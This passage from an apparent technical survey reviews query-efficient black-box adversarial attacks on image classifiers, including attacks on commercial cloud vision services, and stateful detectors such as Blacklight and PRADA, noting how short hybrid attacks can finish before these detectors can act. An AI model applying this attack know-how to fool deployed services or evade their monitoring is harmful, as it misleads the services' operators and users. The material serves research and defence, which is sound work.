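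In Prior-OPT, the attacker combines the random directions into one using single checks, then measures distances precisely along that combined direction and along each surrogate's. The measured slopes set the weights. With $s$ surrogates, the expected square of the estimate's cosine γ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^2] = A + (1-A)\,\frac{1 + 2(q-s-1)/\pi}{D-s}, \qquad A = \alpha_1^2 + \dots + \alpha_s^2$$

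The first term is the contribution of the surrogates, and the second is that of the random directions. The factor 2/π, about 0.64, reflects the information lost by getting only yes-or-no answers from the random directions. Each $\alpha_i$ is measured after removing any overlap with the earlier surrogates, so a second surrogate whose gradient points in the same direction as the first adds nothing.

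For a 299-by-299 photograph, 200 directions and one surrogate with α = 0.05, the formulas give a cosine of about 0.022 for Sign-OPT, 0.025 for Prior-Sign-OPT and 0.055 for Prior-OPT. At this image size, Prior-OPT is more accurate than Sign-OPT whenever α exceeds about 0.0015, a threshold that almost any hint meets. This comparison leaves out the queries needed for the extra distance measurements.

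*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, published in December 2025 by some of the same researchers, added momentum to the ray search. The attacker keeps a running record of earlier steps and estimates the gradient slightly ahead of the current direction. The method is called ARS-OPT without a surrogate and PARS-OPT with one or more. In ARS-OPT-S, the attacker also draws the random directions as coarse 56-by-56 patterns.

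The table shows the average Euclidean distance between the altered pictures and the originals in attacks on Inception-v4, another ImageNet network. Smaller is better.

| Attack | Surrogates | Any wrong label, 2,000 queries | Any wrong label, 10,000 | Chosen label, 2,000 | Chosen label, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 0 | 48.23 | 8.79 | 65.20 | 16.28 |
| Biased Boundary Attack | 1 | 28.44 | 14.19 | 56.28 | 22.63 |
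| Prior-OPT | 1 | 18.13 | 4.03 | 49.84 | 19.80 |
| Prior-OPT | 2 | 13.42 | 3.12 | 42.63 | 17.98 |
| PARS-OPT | 2 | 9.91 | 3.05 | 43.91 | 12.32 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 0 | 25.02 | 3.92 | 59.15 | 7.38 |

When any wrong label counted as success, surrogates helped most at small query budgets. After 2,000 queries, PARS-OPT's images were less than half as far from the originals as ARS-OPT-S's, but by 10,000 queries the gap was small. The Biased Boundary Attack, a 2019 method that gives the surrogate a fixed weight, did much better than Sign-OPT at first but much worse by the end.

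A poorly matched surrogate can also make an attack worse. Ma and colleagues attacked ViT, a transformer, with the convolutional ResNet-50 as the only surrogate. After 10,000 queries, Prior-OPT's average distance was 5.20, compared with 4.57 for Sign-OPT, which used no surrogate. Adding ConViT, a network closer in design to the victim, reduced Prior-OPT's distance to 3.61. Against the Swin Transformer, adding a second surrogate cut the distance from 9.63 to 4.90, and using five cut it to 2.58. Against ResNet-101, most of the gain came from the first surrogate, another ResNet.

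The most recent test in this line of work attacked CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. After 10,000 queries, PARS-OPT with two ImageNet surrogates succeeded on 78.8% of photographs, compared with 30.7% for ARS-OPT without a surrogate and 19.4% for Sign-OPT. The surrogates helped even though CLIP is not an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

Results on targeted attacks partly support Suya and colleagues' doubts. On Inception-v4, with one surrogate or two, Prior-OPT was ahead of Sign-OPT at 2,000 queries and behind it at 20,000. Against the Swin Transformer, Prior-OPT with two surrogates was still slightly ahead at 20,000 (18.33 against 19.95). One difficulty, according to Ma and colleagues, is that a direction that leads to the chosen label on the victim may lead to a different label on the surrogate. The attacker then has to pick a substitute target on the surrogate, and its gradient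 may have little to do with the label the attacker wants.

The best targeted result at 20,000 queries came from ARS-OPT-S, which uses no surrogate. Much of its advantage must come from its coarse patterns, because ARS-OPT without them ended at a distance of 12.69, slightly worse than PARS-OPT with two surrogates. Adding a surrogate to ARS-OPT-S made the final distance slightly larger on Inception-v4 (7.84 instead of 7.38) and on the Swin Transformer (4.30 instead of 3.79).

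## Starting from examples that failed to transfer

An adversarial example made on a surrogate can be useful even if it doesn't fool the victim, because it may still be closer than the original picture to the point where the victim's answer changes. A search that starts there then has less distance to cover. Suya and colleagues tested this idea in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, the same 2019 paper in which they found surrogate gradients too unlike the victim's to guide a search.

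### A head start for the search

Their attack treats each image as follows:

1. The attacker makes a candidate offline by running 100 steps of projected gradient descent against several surrogates at once.
2. The attacker sends the candidate to the victim. If it gets the chosen label, the attack has succeeded with one query.
3. If the candidate fails, the attacker runs a score-based attack that starts from the candidate and not from the original picture. The perturbation limit still applies to the distance from the original.
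4. The attacker can also retrain the surrogates on the victim's answers before moving on to the next image.

For step 3, the researchers used NES and AutoZOOM, another attack that estimates gradients from random directions. They chose hard targets by requiring the victim to output a label to which it normally gave the lowest probability. The table shows queries per success, including queries from failed attempts. The last two columns leave out the images whose candidates transferred.

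| Victim's data | Attack | Candidates that transferred | All images, from original | All images, from candidate | Failed candidates only, from original | Failed candidates only, from candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | NES | 62.8% | 3,284 | 1,000 | 8,254 | 3,376 |
| MNIST | AutoZOOM | 62.8% | 1,610 | 282 | 3,248 | 770 |
| CIFAR-10 | NES | 63.6% | 1,091 | 340 | 1,632 | 934 |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoZOOM | 63.6% | 1,203 | 276 | 2,143 | 781 |
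| ImageNet | NES | 3.4% | 18,797 | 14,430 | 19,030 | 14,939 |
| ImageNet | AutoZOOM | 3.4% | 44,354 | 30,089 | 45,166 | 31,174 |

(The paper gives a limit of 10,000 queries per ImageNet photograph, but the averages show that the real limit must have been higher.)

The attack saves queries in two ways. Some candidates transfer, so a single query replaces a whole search, and the rest give the search a better starting point. The last two columns allow an estimate of how much each contributes. On CIFAR-10 with NES, an attacker who tried each candidate once and, where that failed, searched from the original picture would need about 590 queries per success. Direct transfers therefore account for about two-thirds of the drop from 1,091 to 340, and better starting points account for the other third. On ImageNet, so few candidates transferred that about nine-tenths of the saving came from better starting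 points.

Examples that failed to transfer were nearly always better starting points for query attacks than the original inputs. In the MNIST tests, the original was the better start for at most 28 of 1,000 digits. The exception was victim models trained to resist attacks, where starting from examples made on ordinary surrogates saved few queries.

The 3.4% transfer rate on ImageNet is out of date. In the later survey, Suya and colleagues ran newer transfer attacks on four surrogates and reached targeted success rates of about 80% against DenseNet-201, an ImageNet network. Their limit on pixel changes was slightly looser (16 brightness levels, compared with about 13), and the 2019 targets may have been harder. They also ran the attacks much longer than usual, which raised one method's success rate from below 20% at the customary 40 iterations to nearly 80%. An attacker repeating the 2019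 experiment with these methods would probably save most queries through direct transfers, on ImageNet as well as on smaller images.

### Learning from the victim's answers

Each search also produces hundreds of pictures labeled with the victim's answers, which an attacker could use to make the surrogates more like the victim. Suya and colleagues retrained their surrogates after every 50 digits or every 100 CIFAR-10 photographs. They used only the pictures from the steps of the search, leaving out the noisy ones that NES and AutoZOOM generate to estimate slopes.

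Retraining helped on MNIST, where the transfer rate with NES rose from 60.6% to 76.9% and queries per success fell from 1,000 to 671. It hurt on CIFAR-10, where the transfer rate fell from 65.6% to 40.7% with NES and to 19.7% with AutoZOOM. Queries per success rose from 340 to 427 with NES and from 276 to 459 with AutoZOOM. The researchers had no clear explanation, but suspected that the new training pictures were too similar, since each search produces many near-copies of one photograph. They suggested mixing in ordinary photographs or leaving some surrogates unchanged. They did not try retraining on ImageNet because of the amount of computation required.

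Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback*, had more success by training the surrogate to match the victim's gradients. Their attack, LeBA, alternates between a transfer attack on the surrogate and a series of small changes to the picture, as in SimBA. The surrogate's gradient influences which pixels the attacker tries. After about 20 changes, the attacker runs the transfer attack again from the current picture, which can free a search that is stuck.

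Each small change Δ also gives a measurement of the victim's gradient $g_v$. If the probability of the correct label goes from $P$ to $P'$, then approximately

$$g_v\cdot\Delta \approx \log P' - \log P$$

The attacker can compute the same quantity for the surrogate, $g_s\cdot\Delta$, and adjust the surrogate's weights until the two agree, apart from a scale factor. This requires differentiating a gradient, which standard software can do. LeBA makes an adjustment after every 24 measurements. The attacker also trains the surrogate to return the same scores as the victim, but this helps less. On Inception-v3, matching only the scores reduced the average number of queries from 296 to 277, matching only the slopes reduced it to 258, and doing both reduced it to 244.

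The table shows the average number of queries per successful attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, where any wrong label counts as a success. The attacks in the first three rows use a ResNet-152 surrogate, and Square Attack uses none.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA+, surrogate only chooses pixels | 725 | 717 | 366 | 946 | 1,235 |
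| SimBA++, adds transfer steps | 296 | 187 | 166 | 420 | 555 |
| LeBA, adds learning | 244 | 179 | 146 | 347 | 514 |
| Square Attack | 352 | 401 | 142 | 476 | 670 |

Adding the transfer steps cut queries by more than half on every victim, and learning then saved another 5% to 18%. Some of the learning also carried over to new pictures. Yang and colleagues trained the surrogate on the first 1,000 photographs, froze it, and attacked 1,000 others. Attacks on Inception-v3 averaged 151 queries, compared with 183 for the untrained surrogate. They concluded that the choice of surrogate made little difference to learning, but learning saved no queries when the surrogate was VGG-16 (338 with learning and 337 without).

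### Attacking the easiest pictures first

The number of queries needed varies widely between pictures, so an attacker who can choose among them can use far fewer. In the 2019 tests on ImageNet, among the photographs whose candidates had failed, the tenth that needed the fewest queries took 1,522 each with NES, about a tenth of the overall average. However, it is hard to tell in advance which photographs these are.

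Suya and colleagues suggested ranking the candidates twice. Before sending anything, the attacker ranks them by how many surrogates they fool and how few steps that took, and tries the best ones first. If the attacker needs more successes after trying every candidate once, the attacker uses the victim's scores to rank the failed candidates by how close they came, and starts the long searches with the closest.

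They reported that getting ten successes from 1,000 pictures took 20 queries against a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist attacks. An attacker who took the pictures in random order and searched each one to the end before starting another needed 24,054. Most of that difference comes from postponing the searches. An attacker who tried every candidate once, in random order, needed about 101 queries for ten successes, so the ranking itself saved about 80.

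On ImageNet, the first success took 28 queries, compared with 15,046 for the attacker who searched each picture to the end. The first ranking seems not to have helped with this success. About three of the 100 candidates transferred, so checking the candidates in random order should find one that transfers after about 25 queries.

The second ranking helped more. On the same CIFAR-10 model, the attacker needed 1,248 queries to get ten more successes when ordering the images by the victim's scores, compared with 26,336 in random order. Ranking doesn't help an attacker who has to alter one particular image.

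### A published lead that disappeared

Trying transfer first is so simple that later researchers could easily leave it out of their comparisons. ODS-RGF, which appeared after *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, uses a surrogate to generate many search directions. Its inventors reported that it beat Square Attack, but they gave ODS-RGF four surrogates and Square Attack none, so Square Attack could not try transfer first.

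In their survey, Suya and colleagues repeated the experiment with a third attack, Hybrid-Square. They made a candidate for each image on the same four surrogates, sent it to the victim, and used Square Attack only on the images whose candidates failed.

| Attack | Uses the four surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | no | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
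| Hybrid-Square | yes | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF needed about half as many queries as Square Attack alone, but Hybrid-Square needed less than a tenth as many as ODS-RGF. Hybrid-Square's average of 117 queries probably means that most images needed only one. ODS-RGF uses the surrogates throughout a long search, but never checks whether an adversarial example made on them already fools the target.

### Searching over the weights of the surrogates

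If the first candidate fails, the attacker can make a different one and try again. Cai, Song and colleagues turned this into a systematic search. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022), they introduced BASES, in which the attacker never changes a pixel in response to the victim's scores, but only changes how much each surrogate counts. With $N$ surrogates $f_1,\dots,f_N$ and weights $w_1,\dots,w_N$ that add up to 1, the picture to send is

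$$x^*(w) = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,L(f_i(x'), t)$$

where $L$ is small when surrogate $f_i$ gives $x'$ the chosen label $t$. The search goes as follows:

1. The attacker gives all the surrogates equal weight, makes the picture offline and sends it.
2. If it fails, the attacker picks one surrogate and makes two new pictures, one with that surrogate's weight raised and one with it lowered.
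3. The attacker sends both, keeps the weights that brought the victim closer to the chosen label, and moves on to the next surrogate.

With 20 surrogates, the search adjusts only 20 numbers instead of one for every pixel value. Every picture the attacker sends is also a transfer attack that might work by itself. The attacker needs the victim's scores only to choose between the two sets of weights.

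Cai and colleagues tested targeted attacks with a limit of 16/255. GFCS, the stronger of their two main baselines on most measures, searches along the gradients of surrogate models.

| Victim | BASES success | BASES queries | GFCS success | GFCS queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 95.9% | 3.0 | 89.1% | 101 |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.4% | 1.8 | 95.2% | 76 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 99.7% | 1.8 | 92.9% | 86 |

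These are strong results for targeted attacks, but the 20 surrogates included close relatives of every victim: VGG-13 and VGG-16 for VGG-19, two larger DenseNets for DenseNet-121, and a larger ResNeXt for ResNeXt-50. All were trained on ImageNet, like the victims. Still, the search raised the success rate on VGG-19 from 54% for the first picture, which used equal weights, to 96% after 50 queries. Success rates were lower with ten surrogates and much lower with four.

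Cai and colleagues also tried the attack on Google Cloud Vision, using 100 ImageNet photographs and a perturbation limit of 12/255. They changed the top label on 91% of the photographs, with an average of 2.9 queries. TREMBA, the other main method they compared against, had needed 8 in a similar test.

The test was much easier than getting the skiers labeled as a dog, because any change to the top label counted. Replacing "skiing" with the near-synonym "ski" could have been enough. The average seems to leave out the nine failures. If each failure used 50 queries, the limit in the ImageNet tests, the attacker would need about 8 queries per success. That is still very few for a service whose model and training data the researchers knew nothing about.

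BASES saves queries by doing more computation. Making one image with 20 surrogates took about 18 seconds on a graphics card from 2018, which matters little if the attacker needs only a few images.

### Many candidates when the victim returns only labels

A failed candidate is much less useful against a victim that returns only labels, because decision-based attacks have to start from an image that the victim mislabels, and the victim still labels a failed candidate correctly. The attacker could make a larger change that fools the victim and then shrink it, or keep making new candidates.

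Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transferability of White-box Perturbations*, combined the two in the Dispersed Sampling Attack. In each round, the attacker adds a little random noise to the original, picks one surrogate, and runs the momentum attack on it with a randomly chosen perturbation limit. The noise sends the attack in a slightly different direction each time, so one candidate may transfer where another failed. When a candidate fools the victim, its size becomes the new maximum, and later candidates have to be smaller. The attacker also becomes more likely to pick the surrogate that produced it. The chance of choosing surrogate $i$ is

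$$P(f_i) = \frac{10 + s_i}{\sum_j (10 + s_j)}$$

where $s_i$ is the number of its candidates that have worked so far. The attacker keeps these counts from one picture to the next. If the change is still too large after 100 rounds per surrogate, an ordinary decision-based attack takes over.

On Inception-ResNet-v2, this attack succeeded on 99.1% of ImageNet photographs with an average of 91 queries. A version that made only one candidate and ran the decision-based attack from it succeeded on 78.6%, with an average of 1,492 queries. So with labels alone, making more candidates worked far better than refining one. However, the first query accounted for much of the success, since a single momentum attack on the three surrogates fooled the same model 76.6% of the time.

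Shen and colleagues then attacked image-recognition services from Amazon (AWS), Microsoft (Azure), Baidu and Tencent, using 20 photographs and up to 1,000 queries for each. They compared their attack with a label-only version of the 2019 hybrid attack. The table gives success rates and average query counts under the Euclidean norm, counting each failure as 1,000 queries.

| Service | Dispersed Sampling, success | Dispersed Sampling, queries | 2019 hybrid, success | 2019 hybrid, queries |
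|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 90% | 171 | 45% | 564 |
| Azure | 90% | 133 | 60% | 441 |
| Baidu | 90% | 139 | 65% | 387 |
| Tencent | 100% | 30 | 60% | 415 |

Each of the 20 photographs counts for five percentage points, so small differences mean little. The gap on AWS, 18 successes against 9, is harder to attribute to chance. Under the maximum norm with a limit of 16/255, Dispersed Sampling succeeded on 70% to 90% of the photographs, depending on the service.

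The averages look higher than the Cloud Vision figure partly because they include failures. On AWS, the two failures account for 100 of the average 171 queries, and the 18 successes took about 79 each. The researchers also required a change in the service's major category, so most swaps between near-synonyms didn't count. At the prices they list for such services, $0.30 to $1.50 per thousand requests, 171 queries cost at most about 26 cents.

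### A method with a proof

None of these attacks guarantees success. In *Contract And Conquer*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) proposed an attack that does, under certain conditions. They intended it for auditors, who might need to show that a model fails a robustness standard.

The attacker trains a small surrogate around a single picture. In the ImageNet tests, the attacker first used about 300 queries to get the victim's labels for the picture and its nearest neighbours in a random sample of 10,000. The attacker then repeatedly trains the surrogate, uses it to make a candidate, and tests the candidate on the victim. Each failed candidate joins the training set with the victim's label. The distance between successive candidates must shrink each time by a factor $c$, which the researchers set to 0.99.

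The proof works by running out of room. Suppose every candidate so far has failed.

1. The first candidate lies within a distance $R$ of the original, and each later step is at most $c$ times the one before. Step $n$ is therefore no longer than $c^{\,n-1}R$.
2. Before each new step, the surrogate has learned to label the last candidate correctly, with some margin $m$. If its scores change by at most $G$ per unit of distance, the attacker has to move further than $m/G$ to change its answer.
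3. Once $c^{\,n-1}R \le m/G$, the allowed step is too short, so the attacker can't find another candidate that fools the surrogate.

But the proof assumes that the attacker always finds one, so some earlier candidate must have fooled the victim.

The theorem depends mostly on that assumption. If the victim labels every picture within $R$ correctly, no candidate can succeed, and the attacker will eventually be unable to fool the surrogate either, so the theorem doesn't apply. An auditor therefore can't use it to show in advance that a model is vulnerable, although a successful attack would prove that without the theorem.

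The limit on the number of rounds is also loose. With $R$ = 0.125, as in the experiments, and illustrative values of $m$ = 0.1 and $G$ = 100, the guarantee takes effect after about 480 rounds. The ImageNet experiments used just under 500 queries per picture, including the first 300, and tested ten candidates per round, which leaves enough queries for about 20 rounds. Over 20 rounds, a factor of 0.99 per round shortens the maximum step by less than a fifth. In practice, the attack must have succeeded mainly through ordinary transfer.

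Using only labels, Chistyakova and Pautov fooled ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B on all 100 ImageNet photographs in each test, but the changes were large. On ResNet-50, the maximum change averaged 0.153, or about 39 brightness steps, more than twice the common limit of 16. HopSkipJump averaged 0.361 with about the same number of queries, and GeoDA, another label-only attack, averaged 0.180. None of the rival attacks used ready-made surrogates trained on ImageNet, so the comparison doesn't show whether training a new surrogate for every picture is better than downloading a few and trying transfer first.

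### Surrogates for the same task

Except for *Contract And Conquer*, these attacks start with surrogates that already perform the victim's task well. In the survey's grid, every attack that uses ready-made surrogates to save queries falls in the row where the surrogates' training data fully overlap with the victim's. Suya and colleagues stated this assumption explicitly in 2019, and noted that attackers without such surrogates had so far succeeded only on very small datasets.

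Architecture still matters, though less so if the attacker has enough different surrogates. Cai and colleagues used BASES to make a series of pictures, with VGG-19 as a practice victim, and then tried them one after another on six other models that returned only labels. Nearly all the attacks on five of them succeeded. On the sixth, a large vision transformer, success rose from 18% with the first picture to 63% with the whole series. The 20 surrogates included only one transformer. The researchers point out that suitable sets of models are easy to find for image classification but may not exist for other tasks.

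Shen and colleagues split ImageNet in two and trained the surrogates on one half and the victims on the other. In attacks under the maximum norm, the average number of queries rose from 137 to 448 on VGG-16 and from 264 to 761 on DenseNet-121. On Inception-ResNet-v2 it fell from 386 to 213, probably because a victim trained on half the data is easier to fool. Both halves contained the same thousand classes, collected in the same way, so the difference between the training sets was mild.

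The commercial services are a better test, because their training data and lists of labels differ from ImageNet's. The attacks worked there too, but they used ImageNet photographs, for which public surrogates are especially good. Any wrong label also counted as success. None of the experiments attacked a private model with specialised labels.

An attacker without a suitable surrogate could try to extract one, but that takes more queries than the budgets in this line of work allow. Shen and colleagues tested *DaST* and *DST*, which train a surrogate without real photographs, on CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 4,000 queries. At most 31% of the resulting untargeted examples fooled the victim. Dispersed Sampling, using a single surrogate trained on the other half of CIFAR-10, succeeded at least 94.9% of the time under the same perturbation limit and averaged 93 to 515 queries per picture.

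## Recognising an attack from its sequence of queries

The near-identical queries of a direct attack leave a record on the victim's server. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed detecting attacks from that record instead of judging each picture by itself. (This Chen did not work on ZOO, HopSkipJump or RayS.) Stateful detection works separately from the classifier's verdict on each picture, so it can raise an alarm even if the classifier accepts every picture the attacker sends.

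### Near-copies from one account

The service keeps a history for each account and handles a new picture in three steps:

1. It converts the picture into an encoding, a list of 256 numbers. Chen and colleagues trained a small neural network to give a picture and its rotated or brightened versions similar encodings, and unrelated pictures distant ones.
2. It measures the distance from the new encoding to each earlier one from the same account, and averages the 50 smallest distances.
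3. If the average is below a threshold, it cancels the account and clears the history.

Suppose a service uses three neighbours instead of 50 and a threshold of 5. The distances here are invented.

| New query | Three smallest distances | Average | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's new holiday photograph | 11, 13, 15 | 13 | no |
| A photograph the customer has sent before, slightly cropped | 1, 12, 14 | 9 | no |
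| An attacker's fortieth version of one picture | 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.03 | yes |

Averaging the distance over several neighbours keeps the detector from flagging a customer who sends the same picture twice. An attacker's queries can be much closer together than a customer's. In a simpler detector that compared raw pixels, the threshold was 5.069, while the label-only version of NES sent clusters of queries with an average distance of 0.032.

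Raw pixels are a poor measure of similarity, though, because shifting a picture slightly changes most of its pixel values. When Chen and colleagues disguised their own attack, the detector that compared encodings still caught it 97 times per adversarial example, while the version that compared pixels caught it 12 times.

They tested the detector on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 0.05.

| Attack | Goal | Success | Queries | Detections |
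|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, labels only | a chosen label | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary Attack | a chosen label | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| Local surrogate | the next most likely label | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

The attacker loses an account with each detection, so making one adversarial example with the Boundary Attack would use up 288 accounts. The detector needs 50 earlier pictures and resets after each alarm, so it can raise at most one alarm per 51 queries. Both direct attacks triggered alarms at almost exactly that rate, which means nearly every query after the first 50 was close enough to count.

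It also means that an attack that needs fewer queries loses fewer accounts. RayS needed 328 queries in the tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, which would trigger at most six alarms. BASES, the search over surrogate weights, typically finishes after about three queries, long before this detector has enough pictures to compare.

For the attack in the last row, the researchers trained a small surrogate for each picture, using the victim's labels for random variations of that picture, and then attacked the surrogate offline. This attack triggered the fewest detections per attempt, and Chen and colleagues saw some promise in it. But if failed attempts triggered as many detections as successful ones, it triggered about 586 per success, twice as many as the Boundary Attack, even though its goal was easier. Each surrogate learned only from variations of one picture, so the result is only weak evidence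 about surrogates trained on ImageNet.

An attack prepared entirely on a ready-made surrogate leaves no sequence to recognise, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't detect it.

### One store for every account

A history kept separately for each account can't connect queries that arrive from different ones. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, compared every new picture with recent pictures from all accounts. To make this fast enough, they reduced each picture to a short fingerprint:

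1. The service sorts the pixel values into bins 50 brightness steps wide, which removes most small changes.
2. It lays the values out in a row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values (50 for larger images). A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 such runs.
3. It combines each run with a secret random value and puts the result through a one-way hash, a function whose output nobody can feasibly turn back into the input. Identical runs give identical hashes, while the slightest difference gives an unrelated one.
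4. It sorts the hashes and keeps the top 50 as the fingerprint.
5. It raises an alarm if more than 25 of the 50 match any stored fingerprint.

A pixel value that moves into another bin affects at most 20 of the 3,053 hashes, so near-copies usually share most of their fingerprints. Without the secret value, an attacker can't predict which hashes the service will keep. A million fingerprints take up about 2 gigabytes, and searching 100,000 of them takes a few milliseconds.

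Li and colleagues tested five attacks on four kinds of image, from handwritten digits to ImageNet photographs. Blacklight detected every attack, usually after two to seven queries, though the Boundary Attack took 19 to 48. They also compared the two detectors on CIFAR-10, using a service that rejected detected queries but let the attacker continue from other accounts. ECO in the table is another score-based attack.

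| Attack | Queries detected, 2019 scheme | Attack success, 2019 scheme | Queries detected, Blacklight | Attack success, Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, with scores | 1.8% | 97% | 98.4% | 0% |
| NES, labels only | 1.3% | 85% | 98.4% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack | 1.0% | 82% | 68.8% | 0% |
| ECO | 1.8% | 78% | 99.6% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 1.7% | 100% | 96.4% | 0% |

The 2019 scheme's low detection figures follow from its design, since one alarm per 51 queries is just under 2%. Chen and colleagues meant the attacker to lose an account with each alarm, but the comparison doesn't count that loss. Which detector looks better therefore depends on how hard it is to open a new account.

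The zeros for Blacklight cover attacks of up to 100,000 queries. In seven of the 20 combinations of attack and image type, fewer than half of the attacks finished within that limit even without a defence, so those zeros are less impressive than the ones for CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues suggest clearing the store every day or two to save space. They estimate that, with daily clearing, the fastest of the five attacks would still take about three years to finish attacking one image.

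None of the five used a ready-made surrogate. The test closest to a hybrid attack with very few queries was a simulation in which the attacker knew the victim's gradient exactly. With projected gradient descent, the simulated attacks sent about three queries on average, and Blacklight detected 81% of the attacks. That is a good result for such short sequences, but nearly a fifth of the attacks still went undetected.

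Adaptive attacks later weakened these defences. In tests by Lee, Fang and Chang (*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, 2026), one such attack succeeded against Blacklight on 35% to 55% of ImageNet photographs but on none from CIFAR-10.

### The price of a sensitive detector

A false alarm is a harmless query that the detector mistakes for part of an attack. Chen and colleagues set their threshold so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures would cause a false alarm if a single account sent them all. With 50,000 training pictures, that means 50 false alarms, and in their scheme each alarm closes an account. They note that a real service might need a lower rate.

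Small rates add up over many queries. If each query had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a customer who sent 1,000 pictures would have a 63% chance of at least one. By the same arithmetic, a detector that recognised only 10% of attack queries would miss all 50 queries of a short attack about 0.5% of the time. The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the service responds, since rejecting one upload is a nuisance but closing the account may lose a customer.

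Lowering the false-alarm rate makes attacks harder to catch. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives a limit on how well any detector of this general kind can do. Suppose the service compares features of the pictures, such as encodings, and raises an alarm when the features of two pictures are within a distance τ of each other. Let $M$ be the average distance between two harmless pictures. Converting pictures to features stretches distances by a factor of at least $K_L$ and at most $K_U$.

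If τ is too large, many pairs of harmless pictures fall within it. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far above its average, a false-alarm rate of $\alpha_{fp}$ requires $\tau \le K_U M/(1-\alpha_{fp})$. An attacker's change δ can set off the alarm only if it is no longer than $\tau/K_L$. Together, these give a limit on the detection rate $\alpha_{det}$:

$$\alpha_{det} \le \Pr\left(\|\delta\| \le \frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-\alpha_{fp}}\right)$$

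The right-hand side shrinks as $\alpha_{fp}$ falls or δ grows, but the limit is very loose. Even with $K_U = K_L$ and no false alarms, it stays near 100% until the attacker's changes are about as large as the distance between two unrelated pictures. In Li and colleagues' examples, consecutive attack queries on ImageNet were 20 to 380 times closer together than two unrelated pictures.

The experiments are more informative than the limit. Hooda and colleagues tested two detectors, Blacklight and PIHA, on large collections of photographs and found that catching queries spaced farther apart always meant more false alarms. Wider spacing also made the attack less effective, because slopes measured over longer distances give a worse estimate of the gradient, and steps along those estimates raised the victim model's loss by less.

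### Camera frames and the history of scores

Most of these tests used unrelated photographs as the harmless traffic, but real customers also send near-copies. Successive frames from a security camera show the same car park with one car moved, and thousands of people may upload the same popular picture to a social network. A store shared by all accounts would match those uploads with one another even if none of the users were attacking the model.

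Lee and colleagues tested Blacklight on camera frames and proposed a second check to run after Blacklight compares the pictures. The check uses the victim's confidence scores, which the service can record even if it returns only labels. In a search, each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, so the score for the original label tends to drift. Lee and colleagues expected the scores for camera frames to vary without such a drift.

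Autocorrelation measures the difference. For a sequence of scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ with average $\bar{s}$, the correlation between neighbouring scores is

$$r_1 = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n-1}(s_t-\bar{s})(s_{t+1}-\bar{s})}{\sum_{t=1}^{n}(s_t-\bar{s})^2}$$

If the score for "panda" falls steadily through 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, then $r_1$ is 0.4. If the same five scores come in the order 0.90, 0.85, 0.70, 0.80, 0.75, then $r_1$ is 0. The detector waits until it has at least 15 similar pictures, then applies the Ljung–Box test, which combines correlations like this one over several gaps and calculates how likely they would be by chance. The detector reports an attack if that probability is below 2.5%.

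The table shows how many of 100 sequences of each kind set off an alarm on ImageNet. Each sequence contained 50 queries.

| Sequence | Blacklight, default settings | Blacklight, tuned | With score history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Unrelated photographs | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| One photograph with random noise added | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Successive camera frames | 96 | 0 | 0 |

With its default settings, Blacklight flagged almost every set of camera frames as an attack, including all 100 on CIFAR-10. Tuning removed the false alarms but also more than half of the detections on ImageNet. Lee and colleagues tuned it for overall accuracy, and three-quarters of these sequences were harmless, so the tuning may have put too much weight on avoiding false alarms. An operator who cared more about detecting attacks could choose settings between the default and tuned ones.

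The score history separated the two kinds of sequence perfectly here, but it may do worse elsewhere. The scores for a camera's frames could also drift, for example as it gets dark or as a car approaches a road sign. The method is also slower, taking 20 queries on average to recognise an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. A hybrid attack that succeeds within a handful of queries would be over before the second check began.

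### Queries that train a copy

Extraction queries don't have to be variations of one picture, so a detector can't rely on finding a cluster of near-copies. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) instead examines how the distances between one client's queries are distributed. For each new query, it computes the distance to the nearest earlier query with the same predicted label. Distances between random points in a box roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between ordinary queries to do so too.

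Papernot's augmentation breaks this pattern. If all 784 pixels of a digit move by the full step of 0.1, the Euclidean distance between the old and new versions is $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$, whatever the digit looks like. Hundreds of such queries produce a spike in the distribution instead of a bell curve. Once it has 100 distances, PRADA computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, which is close to 1 for a bell curve, and raises an alarm if the result falls below a threshold.

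PRADA detected Papernot's attack on a digit classifier after 120 queries. The first 100 were the attacker's real digits, so detection took only 20 artificial ones. The full extraction described earlier would have used 6,400 queries. On a road-sign classifier, PRADA detected the same attack after 430 queries. It raised no false alarms at these thresholds, but it missed one of the four attacks on the road-sign classifier because the distances between that attack's queries happened to resemble those between ordinary photographs.

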